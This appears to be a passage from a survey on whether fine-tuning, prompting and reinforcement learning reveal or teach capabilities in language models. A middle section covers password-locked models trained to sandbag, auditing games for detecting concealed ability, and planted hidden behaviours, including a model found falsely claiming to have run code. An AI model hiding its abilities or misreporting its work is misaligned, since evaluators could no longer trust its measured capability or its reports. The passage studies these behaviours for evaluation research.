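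Another explanation is contamination, meaning the test problems were in the training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 3.8%. A model that remembers a problem may also remember its answer, so almost any training that makes it finish its answers could raise its score. On a new benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards led to stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

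A third group found that the effect of clipping was too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that this is peculiar to Qwen. In one experiment, OLMo-2 received strings of random tokens instead of problems, and its answers were rewarded at random. After 500 steps, its accuracy depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem had preceded the random tokens. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper suggests that the instruction can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce. If so, whether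 a model improves depends on its earlier training and the prompt as well as the reward.

Contamination casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' results in particular, because they used the Qwen2.5-Math models and MATH500. Their other tests offer a partial check. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the wind problem raised its score on AIME 2024 from 12.1% to 23.8%, but on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, only from 6.7% to 10.8%. The smaller gain would be expected if the model remembered some of the 2024 problems, but it could also reflect harder problems in 2025 or chance, since each competition has only 30 problems.

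The case against LIMO and s1 is less direct, since they started from a general Qwen2.5 model. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that shared eight-word sequences with the tests from their own dataset, but they could not remove test problems from Alibaba's. Ye and colleagues also tested their model on recent Chinese examinations to reduce this risk, and its score on problems from a 2024 high school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Memorised problems from older American competitions could not easily explain such a large gain.

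### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Even without contamination, a higher score may only mean that the model more often produces solutions it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and training methods.

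An invented example shows why they used large values of *k*. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 200 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems at least once, but the trained model will still solve only A. A test with one attempt would suggest that training had added a capability, although it had only made correct solutions to A more common and eliminated those to B.

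Yue and colleagues report this pattern in real models. They conclude that the base models already had the reasoning paths of the trained models, and that training narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Wang and colleagues' result with an especially hard training problem fits this conclusion. The model almost never produced the correct answer, so training had little to reinforce, and the score on MATH500 rose by only 9 points.

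The conclusion depends on what counts as having a capability. For a user who cannot tell which answers are right, a change from 2% to 90% correct is in practice a new capability. A safety evaluator might say the base model already had the capability, since an attacker who can check the results could use its rare successes.

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when *k* is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 attempts. One correct answer among so many attempts does not prove that the model reasoned its way to it. Researchers have to check the working as well, or use tasks such as programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

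Longer training can bring further gains. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the geometry problem, it could soon solve the problem almost every time, yet its average score on six benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The benchmarks mostly measured accuracy with one attempt per problem, so the gain could still come from solutions the base model produced occasionally. Stronger evidence for a new capability would be a problem that the trained model solves regularly but the base model never solves in a very large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' negative result covers the models and training methods they tested, and does not rule out such a case with longer or different training.

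### Interface code without human examples

The experiment closest to Shameem's demonstrations used a model that had seen very little of the kind of code it was supposed to write. In *UICoder*, Wu, Schoop and colleagues (2024) wanted to generate code in SwiftUI, Apple's framework for building app screens. They started from StarChat-Beta, an openly available programming model with 15 billion parameters. The makers of its main training dataset had accidentally left out repositories of Swift, the language SwiftUI uses, and its later fine-tuning data contained only one Swift example among about ten thousand. Any other Swift it had seen probably came from ordinary web pages.

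Wu and colleagues did not give it SwiftUI programs by people to learn from. They had a large collection of app screenshots and descriptions, without the code, and repeated the following steps:

1. The model writes SwiftUI programs for randomly chosen descriptions.
2. Software repairs some common errors and tries to compile each program, which means translating it into a form the computer can run. Programs that fail are discarded.
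3. CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, scores the resulting screens, and software keeps the best ones.
4. Other software removes near-duplicates.
5. The model trains on the programs that remain.

In each round, the model wrote between 100,000 and 200,000 programs over about a week. The researchers kept only 0.4% of the first batch, which would be roughly 400 to 800 programs. After training on these, the model produced more usable code, which gave it more examples to learn from in the next round. CLIP, which scored the results automatically, sometimes gave high scores to a screen that only displayed the words of the request, so the researchers also compared each result with the original screenshot.

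After five rounds the model had written nearly a million programs. Wu and colleagues then tested the resulting models on 200 new descriptions, using automatic measures and human preferences. They report that these models did better than every other downloadable model they tried and came close to larger commercial ones.

In the first batch, StarChat-Beta could already write some working SwiftUI, but only rarely. Much of the later improvement may have come from making those successes more common, as Yue and colleagues suggest for mathematics. But the compiler also gave the model new information by showing which of its guesses about an unfamiliar toolkit were valid, and the repair software contained some human knowledge of Swift. Over several rounds, the model could have learned parts of SwiftUI that it had at first only guessed, and the experiment cannot separate this from elicitation.

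The experiment needed no human examples of SwiftUI code, but it took weeks of computing and a great deal of training. GPT-3 needed only two samples and no further training to write JSX. This is probably largely because JSX was already more familiar from the web, though GPT-3 was also more than ten times as large, and Shameem did not have to satisfy 200 descriptions chosen in advance.

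## Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities

The small-data experiments could not fully distinguish revealing a capability from teaching one, because the researchers had no independent record of what the model could do at its best. Researchers can address this by hiding a capability on purpose. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly in ordinary use, and keep a way of switching the good performance back on. They then try to recover that performance without the switch, and compare the result with what the model does with the switch on.

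### Locking a capability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer problems well when they came with a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when they didn't. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the problems with weak answers carried a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to learn the right one rather than respond to any odd sentence.

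They locked models on four main tasks. The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Critiques, which explain a mistake in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
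| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key |

Each locked model has two reference scores, one with the password and one without. For example, if a model solves 60% of problems with the password and 10% without it, and fine-tuning without the password raises the lower score to 50%, the fine-tuning has recovered four-fifths of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate sets of problems for locking, fine-tuning and the final test, so the model could not score well by remembering answers.

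### One demonstration or several hundred

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Even with a single demonstration, the model still trained on that example at least 256 times. Greenblatt and colleagues reported whichever number of passes gave the best average test score, which slightly inflates the result.

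They suggest that long answers work better because each one carries more information and is harder to memorise. The correct letter in a four-option question carries at most two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. A model can also memorise that the answer to one question is B without getting better at answering others. A 200-token program shows at every token how a competent answer continues.

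This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the multiple-choice task used a different model, a locking method that Greenblatt and colleagues had chosen because it held better, and training steps a tenth of the size. The amount of information may also matter less than whether the model can memorise it. *Bits That Count*, a paper on the difference between eliciting and teaching, reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of the model's best performance.

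The quality of the demonstrations limited how much of the hidden capability training could recover. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, did better than Llama 7B but did not reach their scores with the password, however many examples they saw. On critiques, even GPT-4's demonstrations left a large gap. The locked model had learned its hidden critiques from a version improved by reinforcement learning, which wrote better critiques than GPT-4. Training on that version's critiques closed most of the gap. When a score levels off, an evaluator may therefore have reached the limit of the demonstrations rather than of the model. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

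Recovery also spread between subjects. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, and when a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped with the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although the results for multiple-choice questions varied by subject. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the model represents "the correct answer" more prominently than "the correct answer in biology", so training it to answer correctly in one subject also makes correct answers more likely in others.

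In one control experiment, fine-tuning on the weak model's answers, which contain none of the hidden skill, unexpectedly raised the score slightly on two of the four tasks. Part of the recovery may therefore come from fine-tuning disrupting the lock, regardless of what the demonstrations contain. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

### Recovery from grades alone

Greenblatt and colleagues tested several forms of reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can supply good demonstrations but a program can check answers. In the simplest, the locked model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and produced so few correct answers that training had little to reinforce. A model locked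 to produce random tokens did not recover at all.

The capability was certainly present, so these failures confirm that a model can have a capability even when reinforcement learning fails to bring it out. Reinforcement learning worked considerably better when the model was first fine-tuned briefly on a few mediocre demonstrations.

### Capabilities that are harder to recover

The forum post *Password-locked models* claims that a password-locked model cannot look much weaker than it is once an evaluator fine-tunes it on high-quality demonstrations. Later experiments only partly support this claim.

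Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods of recovering hidden capabilities in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that only fine-tuning worked in their tests on writing code. It also tests an alternative that changes the network's internal activity while the model answers, without changing the weights. Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this did about as well as fine-tuning. Its success varied on another set of locked models, where it recovered 99% of the performance gap for one version of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

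Fine-tuning did much worse in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The paper compares recovery methods on Mistral models with two kinds of lock, a password and "circuit breaking", which disrupts the internal activity behind the hidden answers. The table gives each model's accuracy after the recovery attempt.

| Method | Password, base model | Password, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
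|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |

An evaluator who used only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated the password-locked models, and one who used only worked examples would have underestimated the circuit-broken base model. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, so one disappointing run is weak evidence that a capability is missing.

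Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that recovering a planted capability is weak evidence that a method works if almost any method would recover it. They built a harder test from a model that finds security flaws in code. The original model found 71.2% of a set of difficult flaws. A password-locked copy reported 0.7%, but this rose to 39.2% when another model questioned it for ten rounds, and to 61.4% after two small training steps on a weaker model's answers. Their new model reported none under any of the prompts tried and 7.8% after the same two steps, though more training did bring out the hidden capability.

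Their figures also show that fine-tuning can damage the capability it is meant to reveal. The original model had no hidden capability, yet 64 steps of training on unrelated conversations cut its score from 71.2% to 32.0%, and the two steps on the weaker model's answers cut it to 23.5%. A low score after fine-tuning could therefore mean either that the model never had the capability or that the training damaged it. Running the same training on a comparable model known to have the capability helps to distinguish the two cases.

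Better methods may also reduce the dependence on good demonstrations. According to Finke and colleagues, Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models using only a weak model for supervision. They fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's annotated work, then used the weak model to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

### Telling a revealed capability from a taught one

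In all these experiments the researchers know that the capability is there, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model does not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes, where "sandbagging" means concealing one's true ability. One team prepared five models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two of them locked and three not, and another team had to work out which were which. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it could also fine-tune them.

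Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both locked models, but it sometimes improved the unlocked models too. The method therefore worked well for finding out what a model could do, but poorly for detecting whether anything had been hidden. Fine-tuning on tasks where the locked models were already doing their best did not restore the hidden performance. The spread of recovered performance from one subject to another that Greenblatt and colleagues observed may therefore depend on both subjects being locked.

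In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose asking whether the model could produce the behaviour before training, given a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' use of pass@*k* rests on the same idea. If the behaviour would have required a long chain of improbable steps, training may have created the capability. The answer depends on how many attempts count as realistic, and Li and Liu offer no single way to measure that.

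How easily a model learns a behaviour may be a better clue to whether it already had that behaviour than how much it improves. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a similar restriction to test for hidden behaviours. They train a model on examples of a behaviour while letting only a fraction of the trainable parameters change, then divide its score by the score it gets when all of them can change. A high ratio suggests that the model already had the behaviour.

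They first planted behaviours such as flattery and laziness in small models. Ten kinds of prompt failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but restricted training distinguished them for all five behaviours. They then tried Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary model that earlier researchers had found falsely claiming to have run code. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found.

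The comparison is imperfect because developers often train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs. The model may have learned these behaviours slowly because of that training rather than because they were absent. The study also examines what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Still, it comes closer than the other experiments to a test that works without a password.

### From planted to natural capabilities

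Nobody deliberately hid GPT-3's ability to write web page code. Whether the results for deliberately hidden capabilities apply to it depends on how similar the two kinds of hiding are, and there is good reason to expect naturally hidden capabilities to be harder to recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained the good behaviour into their models before or while hiding it. With the password, a model had already practised the task that the evaluator would later test, so fine-tuning only had to make it behave the same way without the password. A model may never have practised a natural capability like this. For example, a base model might know the syntax of a rare programming language from scattered forum posts and have seen many descriptions of app screens, but never have written code in that language from such a description. Greenblatt and colleagues call this a difference in "salience", and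 warn that recovery may take many more examples when good answers are less salient. They consider their results more informative about deliberate concealment than about unintentional failures to elicit a capability. Taylor and colleagues likewise caution that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock.

In a small experiment, the amount of data needed to unlock a hidden capability depended on how it had been hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. They locked some models by fine-tuning and trained others from the beginning on data that included the lock. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. That is still a small amount, but a toy task with 32 functions cannot show how the difference would grow in a large language model.

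Planting a hidden capability can also change the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that the modified model should stay about as capable as the original, because researchers can learn little about how ordinary capable models behave from one that has lost its general abilities.

Censorship provides a more natural test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they know at least some of the facts. Three methods worked best for getting truthful answers to 90 test questions: having the model continue a plain document instead of a chat, putting 16 truthful answers on other subjects in the prompt, and fine-tuning on honest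 answers to unrelated questions. None eliminated the false answers.

It is hard to tell how much knowledge remained hidden, because a censored model has no password that unlocks everything it learned, so the maximum is unknown. Casademunt and colleagues took their list of correct facts from another model, GPT-4.1-mini. If one of those facts never appears in Qwen's answers, it may be suppressed, or Qwen may never have learned it. Planted capabilities avoid this problem but are artificial.

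Partly learned facts offer another comparison, in which nobody planted the knowledge deliberately. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to match medical terms with their catalogue codes. The model reached 100% accuracy on the pairings it already had some latent knowledge of, higher than on the others, so prior knowledge evidently helped. However, recalling a code is much simpler than writing a program, and even the half-known codes became reliable only after fine-tuning.

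The locked models show that when a capability is present and ready for use, one example can be enough to bring it out. Shameem's two samples fit that pattern, although they worked through the prompt and GPT-3 had no lock to overcome. It is much less safe to infer from a model's failure that it lacks a capability. GPT-3 failed almost all of the introductory APPS problems, and the password experiments cannot show whether it lacked the skill or had the pieces and never put them together.

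## Theory: why a pretrained model needs so little adaptation

Shameem wrote two examples into a prompt, other researchers fine-tuned on a thousand, and others changed only a few weights. Each adaptation looks small next to pretraining, but examples, weights and words are different units, so it is hard to tell whether the three successes have a common cause. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring all three adaptations in bits, as the length of a computer program.

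### The shortest program that does the task

Computer scientists already measure the complexity of a string this way. A million zeros make a long string, but a one-line program can print them, so the string is simple. A task is harder to pin down, because it has many possible inputs and a program can succeed on only some of them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define a task *T* by its inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches a chosen score δ:

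C(*T* at δ) = the smallest length of *P* for which score(*P*) ≥ δ

Suppose the task is to solve school mathematics problems with 90% accuracy. A program written from nothing would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can call on a language model may need only a few lines. The second definition covers this case. C(*T* at δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has free use of a model's weights, θ. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model holds about the task:

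I(*T* at δ; θ) = C(*T* at δ) − C(*T* at δ | θ)

If the shortest program for a task were 10 billion bits long without the pretrained model and 5,000 bits long with it, the model would hold almost all the information the task requires. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off for "simple" and plot the score against the program length. Critics of the hypothesis found that scores on some tasks keep rising with more training. That finding is consistent with this version, because a higher score may require a longer program.

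Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly. Proving that a 5,000-bit program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will finish running. But any working program gives an upper bound. If a 5,000-bit program scores 72%, the complexity at 72% is at most 5,000 bits, and later discoveries can only lower that bound.

The complexity without a model is even harder to estimate, because researchers would need to find a short program that solves mathematics problems written in plain English without using a model. The experiments therefore measure only program lengths with the model available and do not quantify the information the model holds.

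### Three ways to write a short program

In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus any data included with it. Standard software libraries and the language model don't count toward the program's size. Each of the three familiar ways of adapting a model produces a different kind of program.

| Method | What the program carries | What it does when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples | The examples, compressed | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
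| A few changed weights | The new weights, usually 16 bits each | Adds them to the model, then answers |
| A good prompt | The prompt, compressed | Puts the prompt before each question |

The model itself compresses the text. A token to which it gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten, so text that the model predicts well takes very few bits.

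Even at one bit per weight, the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model can take up far more space than the fine-tuning data. An earlier group compressed the difference to about that size and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, one bit per weight would be 3 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest training dataset takes up only 30 million bits, so a program could include the whole dataset and repeat the fine-tuning in a hundredth of the space.

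Program length does not measure the effort of finding the program. A small set of new weights may have required training on 395,000 problems, and a short prompt may have been found only after many others failed.

### The web page prompt in bits

If Shameem's two samples came to about 400 characters, they would take up 3,200 bits at eight bits per character. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), or 375 times as many, are enough for strong performance on some of their tasks. That is about the size of one photograph from a standard image collection.

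Their own counting method would compress the prompt but add 3,704 bits for the script that uses it. The total would be between 3,700 and 6,900 bits, still less than 1% of 1.2 million.

This comparison of sizes does not measure the complexity of the web page task, because none of the developers recorded GPT-3's score on a fixed set of requests. It does make the demonstrations less surprising, because a prompt of this size is well within the range of sizes that changed the models' scores in the experiments.

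### What the experiments found

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, each taken from the end of its first training stage. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and following instructions with rules that software can check, such as "do not use commas".

On their own, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts. If this was one of them, the script was 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt only about 650. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

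Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% in mathematics with a program of about 151 kilobytes, a gain of six points for about 275 times the length. Even the largest programs hardly improved on that. For instruction following, all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a subset of examples at medium lengths, and added weights among the longest.

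A second experiment complicates the idea that a model gets nearly all its ability from pretraining and needs only a hint to use it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. Pretraining raised the best mathematics score they could get from Olmo3 7B from 1.1%, with random weights, to 67.6%. But reaching the best scores with a pretrained model could take a very long program. Olmo3 7B needed 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instructions, or about 0.6 and 3 megabytes. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself, so the program in effect replaced every weight in the model.

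With the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference, because post-training had already put into the weights most of the information that long programs previously had to supply. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

The program lengths alone do not show whether post-training added new skill or only made an existing ability easier to reach, because a program of several gigabytes has room for a great deal of new skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues lean towards the second reading. Post-training was also substantial, using about 150 gigabytes of text for SmolLM3. That text included training data for both the mathematics and the instruction tests, and the researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain the shorter programs. SmolLM3 also trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between the end of its first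 stage and post-training, so some of the change may have come from those intermediate stages.

The upper bounds can also be very loose. A program of about 14 gigabytes for the untrained Olmo3 7B could ignore the random weights and contain the pretrained model's weights instead, along with the short adaptation that brings the pretrained model to 67.6%. The search covered only programs that could be made from the task's own training data, so it never found this one, and the best score recorded for the untrained model was 1.1%.

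This looseness makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If several different methods all failed to find a short program for a task, that would be evidence against the hypothesis for that task, but a short program might still exist. It would be more damaging if a short program solved school mathematics without a language model, because then the task would not be complex, and the model's success with a short prompt would need no special explanation.

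### Examples as clues to which task is meant

The number of bits in a prompt does not explain how the prompt works. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of document it is reading. During pretraining, a model predicts text better if it can recognise the hidden theme or pattern of a document, which they call its concept. A biography, for instance, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The prediction after a prompt is an average over all the concepts the model has learned, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

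p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose the web page prompt could reflect only two concepts, a tutorial in which code follows every description and a planning document in which one description follows another. The tutorial starts with a probability of 1%, and a description followed by its code is 50 times as likely in a tutorial as in a planning document. One example raises the odds of a tutorial from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of 34%. A second raises them to 2,500:99, or 96%, and the model will almost certainly write code next. The numbers are invented, but they show how two examples can make code the likely continuation when one does not.

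Prompts, however, differ from ordinary documents. A biography would not pair Albert Einstein with "German" and then move on to Mahatma Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the model still identifies the right concept as the number of examples grows, if the evidence within each example outweighs the confusion caused by the transitions between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence.

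The researchers tested the idea on artificial text whose concepts they controlled. They generated 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens, and trained small networks on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as predicted. When the training text came from a single concept, extra examples did not help. When it contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but in random order, learning from examples failed, so the networks needed the documents' structure, not just their vocabulary. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, similar to the effect in GPT-3.

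Donoway and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of uncertainty. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could correctly reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example shows which kind of reply the user wants. If 1,024 tasks were equally likely and each had a different correct answer to the example question, seeing the answer would remove ten bits of uncertainty about which task the user wants.

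A task with many separate parts takes more examples to teach. Suppose training must cover each of 50 unfamiliar page elements at least once, and each example shows one of them at random. Covering all 50 takes about 225 examples on average, because later examples increasingly repeat earlier elements. If the model already learned the elements in pretraining, fine-tuning only has to teach it which notation to use.

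Donoway and colleagues turn this contrast into a measure called excess description length. During the first pass through the training data, they add up the bits needed to encode each answer just before the model trains on it. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

excess description length = total cost during training − *n* × average cost per new answer afterwards

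If ten answers take 50 bits during training and the finished model needs 2 bits for each new one, or 20 bits for ten, the model has absorbed 30 bits that carry over to new cases. Random answers give a result near zero, since memorising them does not help with new ones. Unlike task complexity, this measure can be computed from ordinary training records, although it depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues present their examples as simplified illustrations, but *Bits That Count* reports that in real language models the measure follows different patterns when training elicits a capability and when it teaches one.

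A clear weakness of the account by Xie and colleagues is that their proof assumes the pretraining data contained the right concept. When they gave their networks prompts based on five new concepts, the networks failed to learn from the examples. If a language model learned an entirely unfamiliar task from its prompt, that would therefore count against the idea that it only picks from tasks it already knows. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes research in which networks handled classes of mathematical functions that were not in their pretraining data. Those networks still behaved like a system weighing evidence, so the result counts more against a fixed list of known tasks than against the idea that networks learn from prompts by inference.

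Jordan Singer's home-made layout format combined familiar parts in a new way. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might handle such combinations if they have learned general operations such as copying. It is very difficult to show that a task was absent from real pretraining data. The early tests also used toy settings, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to large language models used in practice.

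### A few directions among millions of weights

Inference about the task could explain why a prompt works without changing any weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that it does not need to set each one separately (*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2020). This may be why a few thousand examples can be enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights.

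Imagine a control panel with *d* dials. Turning one dial shifts all the model's weights together, in a random pattern fixed in advance. Training may turn the dials but may not touch any weight directly:

new weights = pretrained weights + fixed random projection of the *d* dial settings

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to reach 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85%, the target is 76.5%. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 trainable parameters, which take up less than a kilobyte, to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing from about 3,700 training examples. It needed 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions.

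Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller version, RoBERTa-Base, and measured every 10,000 steps how many adjustable parameters it needed to learn each of six tasks. The number kept falling during pretraining, although the model never saw the tasks' training data. Easier tasks needed fewer parameters than hard ones. Larger models also tended to need fewer than small ones, though this comparison used existing models that differed in pretraining as well as size.

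The small number of dials also helps explain why few examples are enough. Aghajanyan and colleagues show that when a model is trained by adjusting *d* dials on *m* examples, its error on new cases exceeds its error on the training examples by at most an amount proportional to √(*d*/*m*). With 207 dials and 3,700 examples, the square root is about 0.24. With 300 million free weights it would be about 285, too large to be a useful limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

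These results come from classification tasks, where a model chooses among a few labels. Guessing can get half the answers right on a two-way choice, so reaching 76.5% is much easier than writing a working page. The bound covers only models trained with the dials, and nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few directions.

Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, apply a similar restriction in everyday fine-tuning. They leave a table of weights *W* as it is and add the product of two thin tables:

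*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 17 million weights. At the smallest setting, *A* is a single column and *B* a single row, so training sets only 8,192 numbers. Adding the product of *A* and *B* to *W* still changes every weight, but only in one coordinated pattern. Training chooses that pattern, which it did not do for Aghajanyan and colleagues' dials. The developer can keep one copy of the original model and attach or remove the adapter. *Tina* (2025) describes training a small reasoning model this way, partly so that users could switch the new behaviour on and off.

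Even the smallest adapters for Llama 3 8B total about 3 million numbers across the whole model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used far fewer by fixing the patterns in advance and letting many layers share the same few settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics with 13 adjustable numbers, which fit into 26 bytes. The model reached 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning but only 83% when trained on worked solutions. With 120 numbers, it reached 95% and 84%, respectively.

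Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain many details of wording that a tiny adapter has no room to store. A reward only marks an answer as right or wrong, so it carries at most one bit. Even with a small adapter, training took 90,000 attempts, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each.

It is also unclear how much training those 13 numbers improved the model. Morris and colleagues give its accuracy before training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, the second figure taken from other researchers, so the gain could be 15 points or fewer than four. The model had already been post-trained, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found with other models that very short programs are enough after post-training. Llama models improved much less, and barely at all with fewer than five numbers. Morris and colleagues think the required knowledge may already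 be in the weights and that training may mainly change the style, for example by making answers longer. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

Low intrinsic dimension would be less convincing as a general explanation if ordinary fine-tuning learned a task well but no small set of directions could capture it. One failed attempt to find such a set would not be enough evidence, because the result depends heavily on the training method. If Morris and colleagues had only trained on worked solutions, they would have concluded that school mathematics needed at least a million adjustable numbers.

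## Scaling studies: do capabilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have tested models of different sizes on arithmetic, examinations and programming to see whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They still disagree about what the results mean.

### The jumps that started the dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay close to random guessing up to some model size and then climb, so extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have predicted that larger models would fail too.

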